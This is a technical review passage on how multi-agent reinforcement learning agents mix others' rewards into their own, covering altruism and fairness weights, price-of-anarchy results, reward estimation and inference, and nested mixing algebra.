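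That didn't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because none of the four angles makes an agent's best action depend on its partner's. The game has the same rewards as the prisoner's dilemma above, where that requires an angle between about 14 and 34 degrees. As expected, the partners learned to always cooperate or always defect, and the best reply to either is to defect. An agent trained with them is badly prepared for a stranger that reciprocates cooperation. Angles of 20 or 30 degrees might have produced more useful partners, though that isn't certain in a repeated game.

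### When everyone shares everything

Setting a = 1, so that every agent trains on the total reward, is the obvious choice if the aim is to make that total high. Wei and colleagues used agents trained this way as a baseline for their formula combining altruism and fairness. They trained pairs of agents on Clean Up, with ten runs per method. In the harder version, the cleaning beam failed half the time.

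With equal sharing, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did none in all ten runs. Selfish pairs divided the work in the same way. With the combined formula, which put a weight of 0.7 on the partner's reward, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. Equal-sharing pairs cleaned nearly as much in total as pairs using the combined formula, but they earned 0.18 apples per step between them, compared with 0.31 for the combined formula and 0.12 for selfish pairs.

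The researchers searched for good weights for their own method, so the size of the gap between equal sharing and the combined formula may depend on tuning. Their separate tests of altruism and fairness are more informative. In Clean Up, agents cleaned more when they put more weight on their partner's reward. More concern for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly but left the total about the same. At the most extreme levels of altruism, equality collapsed, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents.

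In Harvest, altruism accounted for nearly all of the effect. Changing the fairness setting made no clear difference until it reached an extreme value, and even then the agents overharvested. However, the main comparison in Harvest used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs harvested nearly everything on the map, whereas Willis and colleagues later found that selfish groups of two to four agents kept Commons Harvest going in every run. Differences in the game's rules and the learning algorithms may explain the mismatch.

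Equal sharing can fail because it obscures which agent's action earned the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. An agent that stands idle while its partner collects apples receives half the reward for them, and training then makes idling slightly more likely. The agent can settle into idleness even though cleaning would raise the total reward it is trained on.

Adding other agents' rewards also slows learning, because it makes the training reward noisier. Suppose an agent adds six others' rewards to its own at full weight, and all seven rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount. The variance of its training reward is then seven times that of its own reward, so it needs about seven times as much experience to detect the benefit of an action that affects only itself. An action that also helps the others has a larger effect to detect, so the slowdown is greatest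 in games where agents seldom influence one another. Peysakhovich and Lerer list this extra noise among the drawbacks of their method, as do Wei and colleagues.

OpenAI raised the weight on shared reward over the course of training OpenAI Five, a system that in 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls this weight team spirit and uses it to mix each player's own reward with the team's average. At a team spirit of 1, all five players train on the same reward. That was the eventual goal, because the team wins or loses together, but a lower weight early on gave each player a clearer signal about its own play.

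Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, phased out reward mixing during training. Their agents stood for countries negotiating over emissions. Each could make binding offers of the form "we will cut this much if the average cut is at least that much". Under this scheme the best joint outcome is already stable for selfish countries, so, as in a stag hunt, the agents only have to find it. Each agent began by maximising nearly the average reward. The researchers then gradually lowered the weight on that average to zero, where it stayed for the last third of training. They hoped that the agents would reach a good agreement while the average still counted and keep to it once they were selfish.

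Heitzig and colleagues tried several schedules of this temporary altruism, and none significantly improved final rewards. The paper's main text is more positive and lists it among several changes that tended to raise the countries' ambition. The learning algorithm may explain the lack of improvement. In a simple test with two countries, the total reward was 1.442 without negotiation and 1.496 at best. Ordinary selfish learners reached only about 1.47, even though the optimum was a stable outcome. Heitzig and colleagues had to use the algorithm that came with the competition they had entered, and they recommend trying temporary altruism again with a better one.

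The two schedules had different purposes. OpenAI's players ended training with fully mixed rewards and needed a clear signal at the start, whereas the simulated countries had to keep cooperating after the mixing ended. Neither result shows that the other schedule would fail in the setting where it was used.

### How care can make the worst outcome worse

Even perfect learners can end up worse off when they care more about each other's rewards, because a game may have several equilibria and the added care can stabilise a bad one. The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is, by dividing its total cost by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is as good as possible.

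Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who mix their own cost with the total cost. Their formula is equivalent to the additive form, with their altruism level equal to a. One of their main examples is the linear congestion game, where players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource becomes more costly in proportion to the number of players using it. If all players have the same a between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy for this class of games is

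(5 + 4a)/(2 + a).

The price of anarchy rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 at a = 1. Caragiannis and colleagues derived the formula for these values in equilibria without randomisation, and Chen and colleagues showed that it also covers broader kinds of equilibrium, including the long-run behaviour of players who learn from repeated play.

Cost-sharing games show most simply how this can happen. Ten players need a service that two providers offer. One provider charges a total of 20 and the other a total of 1, however many players use them, and users of the same provider split its charge equally. All ten players are with the expensive provider, paying 2 each. A selfish player would switch, because it would pay 1 alone instead of 2. But the other nine would then have to cover the full 20, which is 2 more than they pay now. A player with a = 0.5 counts half of that increase, which cancels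 out the 1 it would save, so it has no reason to switch. The group therefore keeps paying a total of 20 when it could pay 1.

Selfish players would get stuck in this way only if the expensive provider charged 10 or less. In general, n players can get stuck at prices up to n/(1 − a), a limit that grows without bound as a approaches 1.

| Type of game | Selfish | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
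| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, each player picks one resource from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, ten players | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Utility games, where added resources bring diminishing benefits | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Care helps in the second row, though that row covers only equilibria without randomisation. Care also helps in the stag hunt, unlike in the cost-sharing example. In the stag hunt, an agent that stops gathering and hunts alone doesn't harm its partner, so care gives it no reason to keep gathering. In the cost-sharing example, a player that leaves the expensive provider harms the others, at least until they follow. Care therefore keeps a group in a bad equilibrium when the first agent to leave would harm those who remain.

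These are worst-case figures and don't predict what a typical group will do. The best equilibrium tends to improve with care. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium has a cost at most 2/(1 + a) times the minimum, so at a = 1 at least one equilibrium is optimal. More care can therefore widen the gap between the best and worst equilibria, and which equilibrium a group reaches depends on how its members learn.

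*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) identifies a class of games in which altruism leaves the standard bound on inefficiency unchanged. In these games, each player's own cost equals the amount its presence adds to the group's cost. A selfish player's cost therefore already includes all the harm it does to others, so counting their costs too doesn't change its choices.

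In another version of the model, players care about particular people, with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each. For linear congestion games, the price of anarchy is then 17/3, or about 5.7, compared with at most 3 when everyone cares equally about everyone. A player may spare its friends at the expense of players it does not care about. This matters for the many designs in which agents care only about their neighbours or teammates.

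### Caring only about neighbours

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, connected learning agents in a network. Each agent added only its neighbours' raw rewards to its own, at full weight. They trained groups of five on Clean Up and Harvest in seven networks, with five runs each, and also tried groups of 7, 9 and 20.

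In Clean Up, at least one of the best-connected agents became the main cleaner and earned the least. The clearest case was the star network, in which one central agent is connected to four others that have no other links. In all five runs, the central agent did the cleaning and ate almost no apples. Selfish agents in the same set-up earned only about 3 apples each, so the star network did solve the problem of the dirty river, but at the central agent's expense.

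Gao and Ventresca attribute the pattern to network position, but a simpler explanation is that the agent at the centre of the star is the most altruistic of the five. Their formula adds up the neighbours' rewards instead of averaging them, so the central agent gives its own reward a fifth of the total weight, while each outer agent gives its own reward half. Repeating the experiment with averages would show how much of the effect comes from position itself.

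Other patterns of care changed who did the cleaning. When agents cared only about neighbours with whom they formed a closed triangle, the triangle's members split into cleaners and harvesters, and agents outside it ate apples without cleaning. When agents cared about the neighbour on the shortest path to the network's most central agent, that central agent became a free rider because the others were working for it.

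In Harvest, well-connected agents often fired the punishing beam more than others, even though this lowered their own reward. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishing agents that were depleting the neighbours' apples. In the star network, the central agent learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at each other, and the group earned less than in any other network.

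The most widely repeated finding about strong care in Clean Up and Harvest is that agents divide into workers and beneficiaries. McKee and colleagues found this division among uniform altruists, Wei and colleagues among equal sharers, and Gao and Ventresca in their networks, using different formulas and learning algorithms. The total reward can be high in all these cases, so researchers also need to report how rewards are distributed.

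### Setting the weight from human data

Most designers choose the weight on others' rewards by trying several values and keeping the best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive it from human data instead. In the data they used, 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their own happiness. Mehta and Shah used these ratings to estimate how much worse participants felt about a partner's bad outcome when their own choice had caused it, and arrived at a guilt weight of 1.118.

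They then trained two agents on a similar task. An agent that chose the lottery paid a penalty equal to the guilt weight times the amount by which its partner's result fell short of the lottery's average. This penalty is narrower than raw mixing because it counts only the partner's bad luck, and so it makes the agent more cautious. A raw mixer also counts the partner's good luck. The two cancel on average, so if both agents face the same choice, a raw mixer with any positive a chooses the same as a selfish agent.

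| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| Human participants | 0.484 |

The close match between the last two rows does not establish that human data can supply the right weight. The standard error of the estimated weight is 7.39, more than six times the estimate of 1.118, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from 10 (p = 0.44). Each weight also had only one training run. The experiment does show that behaviour can depend steeply on the weight, since doubling it from 0.5 to 1 more than doubled the share of safe choices.

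Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, replaced the others' rewards with a learned group term. They ranked complete runs of an apple-harvesting game by how well the group withstood disruptions, based on the number of apples left, how equally agents consumed apples and how long they went without eating. From this ranking they inferred a reward function that favours the better runs. Agents trained on a combination of this reward and their own more often prevented the apple supply from collapsing, and they maintained their performance under disruption. This agrees with the broader finding that mixing individual and group reward can prevent overharvesting. However, the group term depends on the state of the game rather than on the other agents' rewards, so this is not a direct test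 of raw mixing.

### Language models trained on both players' payoffs

The agents in all these experiments started untrained and learned a single game. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to a language model, which has already learned something about cooperation. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, by having it play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. One of their reward schemes gave the model the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the additive form with a = 1. Another penalised it for defecting against a player that had just cooperated.

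The model learned strategies that fitted these rewards, and the training could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the learned strategies carried over to other games with two players and two actions. An agent trained only on Clean Up has no comparable way to apply what it learned to a different game. But the new games closely resembled the training game, and transferring cooperation from one payoff table to another is a much easier test than transferring it to open-ended tasks, where nobody has written down what each party gains.

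## Estimating a reward the agent cannot see

In the experiments described so far, the simulator usually gave each agent the others' rewards. Outside a simulator, an agent can rarely observe those rewards. A delivery robot can see a pedestrian step aside, but it can't see how much the pedestrian minded. Some designs therefore have the agent estimate what reward it would get in the other agent's place. Others have it infer the other agent's goals from that agent's behavior. Either estimate may differ from the other agent's raw reward, which raw mixing requires.

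### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had a robot imagine itself where the other agent stands. Their method, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. The robot learns one set of values from its own reward alone. It acts on a second set, which it trains towards a weighted average:

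β·(own value after the action) + (1−β)·(own value if the two agents then swapped places).

The weight β sets how selfish the robot is. At 1 the robot is an ordinary selfish learner, and at 0 it considers only the other's imagined situation. The robot uses the first, selfish set of values to imagine that situation, so the estimate includes none of its own care for others.

In the first test, the robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it keeps running, and when the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The robot's reward does not penalise harming the cat, but the robot learns that collisions can be bad for itself and so avoids inflicting them on the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but were slower to learn to survive, because the cat was the only danger in the room and harming it made the robot safe.

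In the second test, a robot and a human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to its collector, and each later one was worth 0.1 less. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

These demonstrations are small, and hand-written code did the hardest part, which was constructing the swapped view for the robot even when the cat was out of sight.

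### A reward model learned from one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues replaced much of that hand-written machinery with a learned model. Each agent i trains a small network, f_i, to predict its own raw reward from what it observed (o), what it did (a) and what it observed next (o′). It then gives the network the same information about agent j:

estimated reward of j = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′).

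The result is the reward agent i would have got for doing what agent j just did. In the main experiments, all agents get the same rewards for the same events, and each agent's observation shows the map from that agent's position. An agent that has learned to predict the reward for eating an apple can therefore recognise when another agent eats one. Under these conditions, the estimate approximates the other agent's raw reward, and adding it to one's own reward is raw mixing.

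An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its reward model would soon lose the ability to predict the reward for eating one. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own past experiences with a nonzero reward and keeps training the model on them. For the first 20,000 steps, the agents learn only from their own rewards while their models improve.

Like the inequity-averse agents described earlier, these agents compare running totals in which older rewards fade. A running total can mislead, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor although apples are about to grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this by adding the value that agent i's own critic gives to agent j's next observation. (That critic may itself have learned from rewards that include care, so the look-ahead can feed care back into the estimate.)

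The agent can use the estimates in its reward or in its policy update. In the reward version, it adds its concern for others to its reward, so both its policy and its critic learn from the sum. The update version leaves the reward and critic unchanged and adjusts how strongly the agent reinforces each action. The agent scores how much better things went than its critic predicted, both for itself and for every other agent, using its own reward model and critic to score the others. It then adds a weighted average of the others' scores to its own. If the others do better than predicted just after agent 1 cleans the river, agent 1 becomes more likely to clean.

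The update version doesn't maximise any fixed shaped reward. It also rescales all the scores before combining them, so a weight of 3 in this version can't be compared with a = 3 in the additive form, and thresholds such as 2/3 for the prisoner's dilemma don't apply.

### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested both versions on Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. In Escape Room, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. A selfish agent has no reason to pull. The best possible total is 2·10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull and two are at the door.

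The agents had either pure benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome to an agent's own reward, or inequity aversion, which penalises differences between agents' outcomes. Mohamed and colleagues also tried social value orientation. The table gives averages over eight training runs, with settings chosen for a high total.

| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
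|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The estimates were good enough for agents to cooperate in all three games, but the right design depended on the preference. Inequity aversion did poorly in the update version, where being ahead of others only shifts weight between scores and carries no penalty for the agent. Benevolence in the reward version failed completely in Escape Room without the look-ahead, because no agent had reached an open door and so no reward model had learned the reward for doing so.

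The update version averages over the other agents, so each one's outcome counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using it reached 93 per cent of the best total with five agents but 0 per cent with twelve. At every size from two to twelve, at least one design using estimates reached the best total, but with five or more agents only two or three of the 16 variants came close.

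Rewards were hardest to estimate in Commons Harvest. The reward model there relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam was far larger than the reward of 1 for an apple. Benevolent agents using estimates still achieved nearly twice the total of selfish agents. On average, they ate their apples at step 195 of an episode, whereas selfish agents ate theirs at step 46.

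Part of the improvement in this game may come from rescaling the reward, which can affect training by itself, rather than from concern for others. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents on only their own reward, rescaled. These agents gathered 302 apples, and their poorest member got 31, more than the poorest member of any caring group.

### Who bears the cost

With true rewards and pure benevolence, five agents in Clean Up gathered about 1,530 apples, but the poorest earned nothing. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and did almost none. The same division into workers and beneficiaries appeared in other experiments with strong care.

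Benevolent agents that could not see each other's true rewards and put estimates of them into their own reward gathered 1,512 apples, but the poorest agent still got nothing. Using the estimates in the update instead raised the poorest agent's return to 83, although the two lowest earners still did 89 per cent of the cleaning.

The inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead shared the work and the apples. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group's total was only 12 per cent below that of the benevolent agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards interfere with inequity aversion, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents given the true rewards stopped eating.

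The look-ahead probably contributed more to the improvement than hiding the rewards did. With five agents, it roughly doubled the total, and without it, agents using estimates did worse than agents using true rewards. The seven-agent result complicates this explanation, because agents using estimates without the look-ahead gathered 1,069 apples, while agents using true rewards gathered only 345. Mohamed and colleagues haven't isolated the cause. A fair comparison would also give the look-ahead to agents with true rewards, on a fully visible map.

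In Commons Harvest, one of the benevolent agents with true rewards took about 560 of the group's 657 apples, a near monopoly. In Escape Room, some agents have to take a loss in every episode. Without further measures, the same three agents lost 1 each time while the other two gained 10.

To spread that loss across the agents, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes and reduced its gains whenever it had been ahead. The lever role then rotated. In one five-agent group, the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on who would pull the lever next. Each agent pulled it at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled only 18 per cent of the time.

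### When agents see only part of the map

In a further test, each agent saw only a 15-by-15-cell window around itself. Benevolent agents using the update version gathered about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, as many as with the full map. In Commons Harvest, they gathered 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents.

The inequity-averse agents, which had shared evenly before, now earned nothing in Clean Up, even though their reward estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure. Without it, these agents gathered 111 apples. Inequity-averse agents given the true rewards also gathered nothing with the look-ahead, but 573 apples without it. The look-ahead made the critic value views of parts of the map that it had never learned to evaluate from those positions, and the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

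Even in this test, each agent received the others' windows during training, including parts of the map outside its own view. Mohamed and colleagues describe their agents as needing only information they could have obtained by watching. That is true when every agent sees the whole map, but with small windows, the agents use observations they could not have made themselves. A robot on a street, for example, would not have access to the feed from a stranger's camera.

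*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses visible expressions, which are easier to observe than rewards. A fixed network produces these expressions from an agent's internal states, such as how well fed it is. An agent learns to infer its partner's state from the partner's expression and can then pass food when the partner needs it most. The agent estimates a need rather than a reward, however, and both agents use the same expression network, so a given state produces the same expression in either agent.

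### Projecting one's own tastes

Methods that put the observer in the other agent's place are all limited by the assumption that the other agent likes what the observer likes. A robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, for example, should not conclude that a cat would enjoy it too. Bussmann and colleagues recognised this limitation. Their method follows the golden rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, which they contrast with the platinum rule, to treat others as they would like you to treat them.

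Giving more weight to the other agent's reward makes this mistake worse. Suppose agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple, while apples make agent 2 ill and give it −1. With the additive form and projected rewards, agent 1 adds a to its own reward every time agent 2 eats an apple. The higher a is, the more effort agent 1 will put into feeding agent 2 apples.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder case in Clean Up, in which two of the five agents got a reward of 2 per apple and the other three got 1. The poorest agent was still better off in groups that used estimates than in groups that saw the true rewards (101 against 1 under benevolence, and 224 against 117 under inequity aversion). But no group took the difference in tastes into account. Even in groups that saw the true rewards, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. Projection therefore did no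 harm here, but only because the groups with accurate information didn't use it to account for the difference either. Since all five agents liked apples, the test doesn't cover agents that get their rewards from different events or want opposite things.

One way to reduce the error is to keep one's own goals out of the estimate. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the agent random reward functions unrelated to its task. The agent learns from its own experience how much of each reward it could collect from each situation. It then uses those values to score the other agent's situation, and compares the score if it acts with the score if it does nothing. The average score is in effect an estimate of how many options the other agent has. An agent that can't move, for example, scores low because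 it can collect little of any reward.

They tested it in a small grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It gets no reward for rescuing anyone, but it can get stuck in a vat itself and learn from that experience. In all four layouts with a trapped person, it rescued them in at least 99.5 per cent of episodes. Without the added terms, it almost never rescued anyone unless the vat stood in its way. A separate penalty for reducing its own options stopped it from smashing empty vats.

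Empathic DQN did poorly in the same game when the rescue required a detour, and Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak. Its formula suggests, more specifically, that it failed because it counts the other's situation only one step ahead, and the first step of a detour does not yet help the person in the vat. Tong and colleagues add their estimate to the reward, so the agent can plan several steps towards a rescue.

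Random rewards keep the agent's own task from affecting the estimate, but its body and experience still affect it. The agent still assumes that a situation limits others in the same way it would limit the agent itself, so it would also try to rescue someone who had climbed into the vat for a bath.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) avoids projection by giving the agent a set of possible reward or value functions for the others, each with a probability. The agent adds their expected value, multiplied by a weight, to its own reward. A designer can therefore describe preferences that the agent doesn't share. In one example, a neighbour loses 20 whenever anyone crosses a garden, but the agent doesn't mind crossing it. With a weight of 1 on the neighbour, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third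 agent to take the longer route.

In another of their experiments, two agents each need the only key to a factory. A selfish first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the second's reward a weight above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each threshold is the first agent's loss divided by the second's gain.

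Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where the probabilities should come from, but suggest observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. An agent that estimates them by watching how others behave faces a new problem, because an agent's behaviour reflects everything it pursues, including any care for others.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the observed actions would have been good choices. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) used it to infer the reward guiding each member of a simulated two-player search-and-rescue team. Their method first estimates which of several typical reward profiles each player fits. It then infers each player's reward while simulating how the teammate would behave. It recovered the true rewards,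 but the results depended heavily on the choice of profiles.

*EMOTE* (2023) combines inference with projection. The learner infers the other agent's reward from that agent's behaviour, and uses its own learned action values as a reference to narrow down the many reward functions that could explain the same actions.

Unlike projection, inference from behaviour can reveal that another agent gets negative reward from apples. But an agent trained on a shaped reward acts to increase that reward, so its behaviour reveals the shaped reward rather than the original one. Suppose an agent cleans the river while its partner eats. Its shaped reward may include its partner's reward, or it may be rewarded directly for cleaning. An observer that allows only for selfish motives will conclude that the agent is rewarded directly for cleaning.

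Villin and Dimitrakakis worked out when an observer can tell the two apart. In their model, each agent uses the additive form of raw mixing, with a single altruism level λ that multiplies the average of the others' raw rewards. The agents know one another's raw rewards and apply the same λ to everyone, and each agent's raw reward depends only on the situation and its own action. The mathematical results also require that agents choose better actions more often, according to a specific rule, and that their choices are in equilibrium.

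Watching a single group isn't enough to identify the raw rewards, even if the observer knows every λ, because many raw rewards that differ by potential-based shaping fit the same behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that the observer can recover each λ exactly, and each raw reward up to a constant, by seeing every agent in two groups whose other members affect the situation in sufficiently different ways. One extra agent can be enough to form these groups. The method works because an agent's own raw reward stays the same when it changes groups, while the other rewards it cares about change with the group's members. If the cleaner stops cleaning when paired with someone who has no interest in apples, it was probably cleaning for its partner.

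They tested this on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. On a scale where 1 is the error expected from guessing, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 with observations of several groups and 0.352 with observations of only one. An existing method that they adapted for comparison, which could learn from only one group, had an error of 0.855.

In a simulated kitchen, researchers inferred the rewards of three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that gave the remaining chef's inferred reward a chosen weight. With estimates from several groups, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With estimates from the existing method, raising the weight didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the inferred reward was wrong.

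The theory assumes that the observed agents already know one another's raw rewards, although the observer doesn't know them. It also assumes that agents have no favourites, so it doesn't cover an agent that behaves differently from group to group because it cleans only for its friends. The experiments are small, and the largest, the kitchen, had 3,420 states.

### Nested mixing by accident

An agent that infers a caring partner's reward from its behaviour, without separating out the care, adopts nested mixing even if its designer intended raw mixing. Suppose agent 2 trains on u_2 = r_2 + 0.5·r_1. Agent 1 watches it, correctly infers u_2, takes this for agent 2's raw reward and adds half of it to its own:

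u_1 = r_1 + 0.5·(r_2 + 0.5·r_1) = 1.25·r_1 + 0.5·r_2.

The designer wanted agent 1 to give agent 2's raw reward half the weight of its own. The actual ratio is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so agent 1 is more selfish than intended, because the agent 2 reward it mixes in already includes some of agent 1's own reward.

This can be enough to change what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a = 0.7 makes cooperation an agent's best reply whatever the other agent does. If agent 2 has that weight and agent 1 adds 0.7 of agent 2's inferred shaped reward, agent 1 trains on 1.49·r_1 + 0.7·r_2. The ratio of its weight on r_2 to its weight on r_1 is now about 0.47, below the threshold of 2/3, so its best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

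In larger groups, agent 1 also takes on its partner's preferences about other agents. Suppose agent 2 trains on r_2 − 0.5·r_3, which rewards it when agent 3 does badly. If agent 1 adds half of that reward to its own, it ends up with r_1 + 0.5·r_2 − 0.25·r_3. It now works against agent 3, although its designer did not give any agent's reward a negative weight.

These figures depend on agent 1 inferring the reward's scale correctly, and behaviour alone may not reveal that scale. Doubling a reward leaves the best actions unchanged, so an inferred reward can easily be twice as large as it should be, in which case a weight of 0.5 works like a weight of 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention the general problem that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and they doubt that adjusting the weights will always solve it.

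Agent 2 may also be inferring agent 1's reward from its behaviour. It then infers that agent 1 is pursuing 1.25·r_1 + 0.5·r_2, adds half of this estimate to its own raw reward, and trains on 0.625·r_1 + 1.25·r_2. This changes agent 2's behaviour, so agent 1 revises its estimate, and each round counts the agents' concern for each other again.

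## Weighting others' shaped rewards

If both agents keep revising their estimates in this way, the weights converge. Agent 1's weights on r_1 and r_2 go from 1.25 and 0.5 to about 1.31 and 0.63, then to 1.33 and 0.66, approaching 4/3 and 2/3. The ratio of the r_2 weight to the r_1 weight, which had dropped to 0.4, returns toward the 0.5 that the designer intended. Agent 1 was too selfish only because it counted agent 2's care for it while agent 2 did not yet count agent 1's.

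### Two agents in the additive form

A little algebra gives the final weights without any rounds of revision. Let the agents care about each other's shaped rewards with weights a_1 and a_2:

u_1 = r_1 + a_1·u_2 and u_2 = r_2 + a_2·u_1.

Putting the second equation into the first gives u_1 = r_1 + a_1·r_2 + a_1·a_2·u_1. Agent 1's shaped reward now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and dividing gives

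u_1 = (r_1 + a_1·r_2)/(1 − a_1·a_2),

provided that a_1·a_2 is below 1. The top of the fraction is exactly what agent 1 would train on under raw mixing, and the bottom is a positive number that no action can change. Nesting therefore makes the reward larger without changing which action is best. In the Clean Up example, with raw rewards of 2 and 6 and both weights at 0.5, agent 1's shaped reward is 5/0.75, or about 6.7, instead of 5.

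The thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma also stay the same, so two agents with a = 0.7 again always cooperate when both nest.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, treat the same problem for people making decisions together. They discuss an objection from the decision analysts Bell and Keeney that nested care counts the same benefit twice, because agent 1 gains from its own reward and again from agent 2's satisfaction at that reward. Double counting does inflate the totals. In the example, agent 1's raw reward ends up with a weight of 4/3, but the weight on agent 2's reward grows by the same factor, so the double counting favours neither agent.

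### Two agents in the convex form

The convex form behaves differently. The equations are now

u_1 = (1−α_1)·r_1 + α_1·u_2 and u_2 = (1−α_2)·r_2 + α_2·u_1,

and the same substitution gives

u_1 = ((1−α_1)·r_1 + α_1·(1−α_2)·r_2)/(1 − α_1·α_2).

Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, derive this formula by having each agent recompute its reward from the other's previous reward until the rewards stop changing. Simon and colleagues derive it by solving the equations directly. The formula gives an answer unless both weights are exactly 1, because then each agent's reward is defined only as equal to the other's.

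The effective weights are the weights that agent 1's shaped reward ends up putting on the two raw rewards. They still add up to 1, but they now depend on agent 2's settings as well as agent 1's. In the table, agent 1's weight stays at 0.5 while agent 2's varies.

| α_2 | Effective weight on r_1 | Effective weight on r_2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
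| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The more generous agent 2 is, the less weight agent 1 gives to agent 2's own reward. In the last row, agent 2 puts all its weight on agent 1's shaped reward and none on its own reward, so both agents end up optimizing r_1.

The two forms differ because agent 2's shaped reward, u_2, contains different amounts of r_2. In the additive form, u_2 contains r_2 at full weight, however much weight agent 2 gives to agent 1's reward. In the convex form, u_2 contains only (1−α_2)·r_2, so an agent that adds u_2 to its own reward receives less of r_2.

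The effect of a weight on another agent's shaped reward depends on that reward's scale. Suppose agent 2 trains on 0.5·r_2 + 0.5·u_1, and its designer doubles that to r_2 + u_1. Agent 2's best actions stay the same. But if agent 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on the doubled reward, the ratio of r_2's weight to r_1's in agent 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as under raw mixing. Simon and colleagues warn that rescaling one person's values requires adjusting the weights to match. Designers who mix in shaped rewards can easily overlook this, because the scale of a shaped reward often looks like an unimportant implementation detail.

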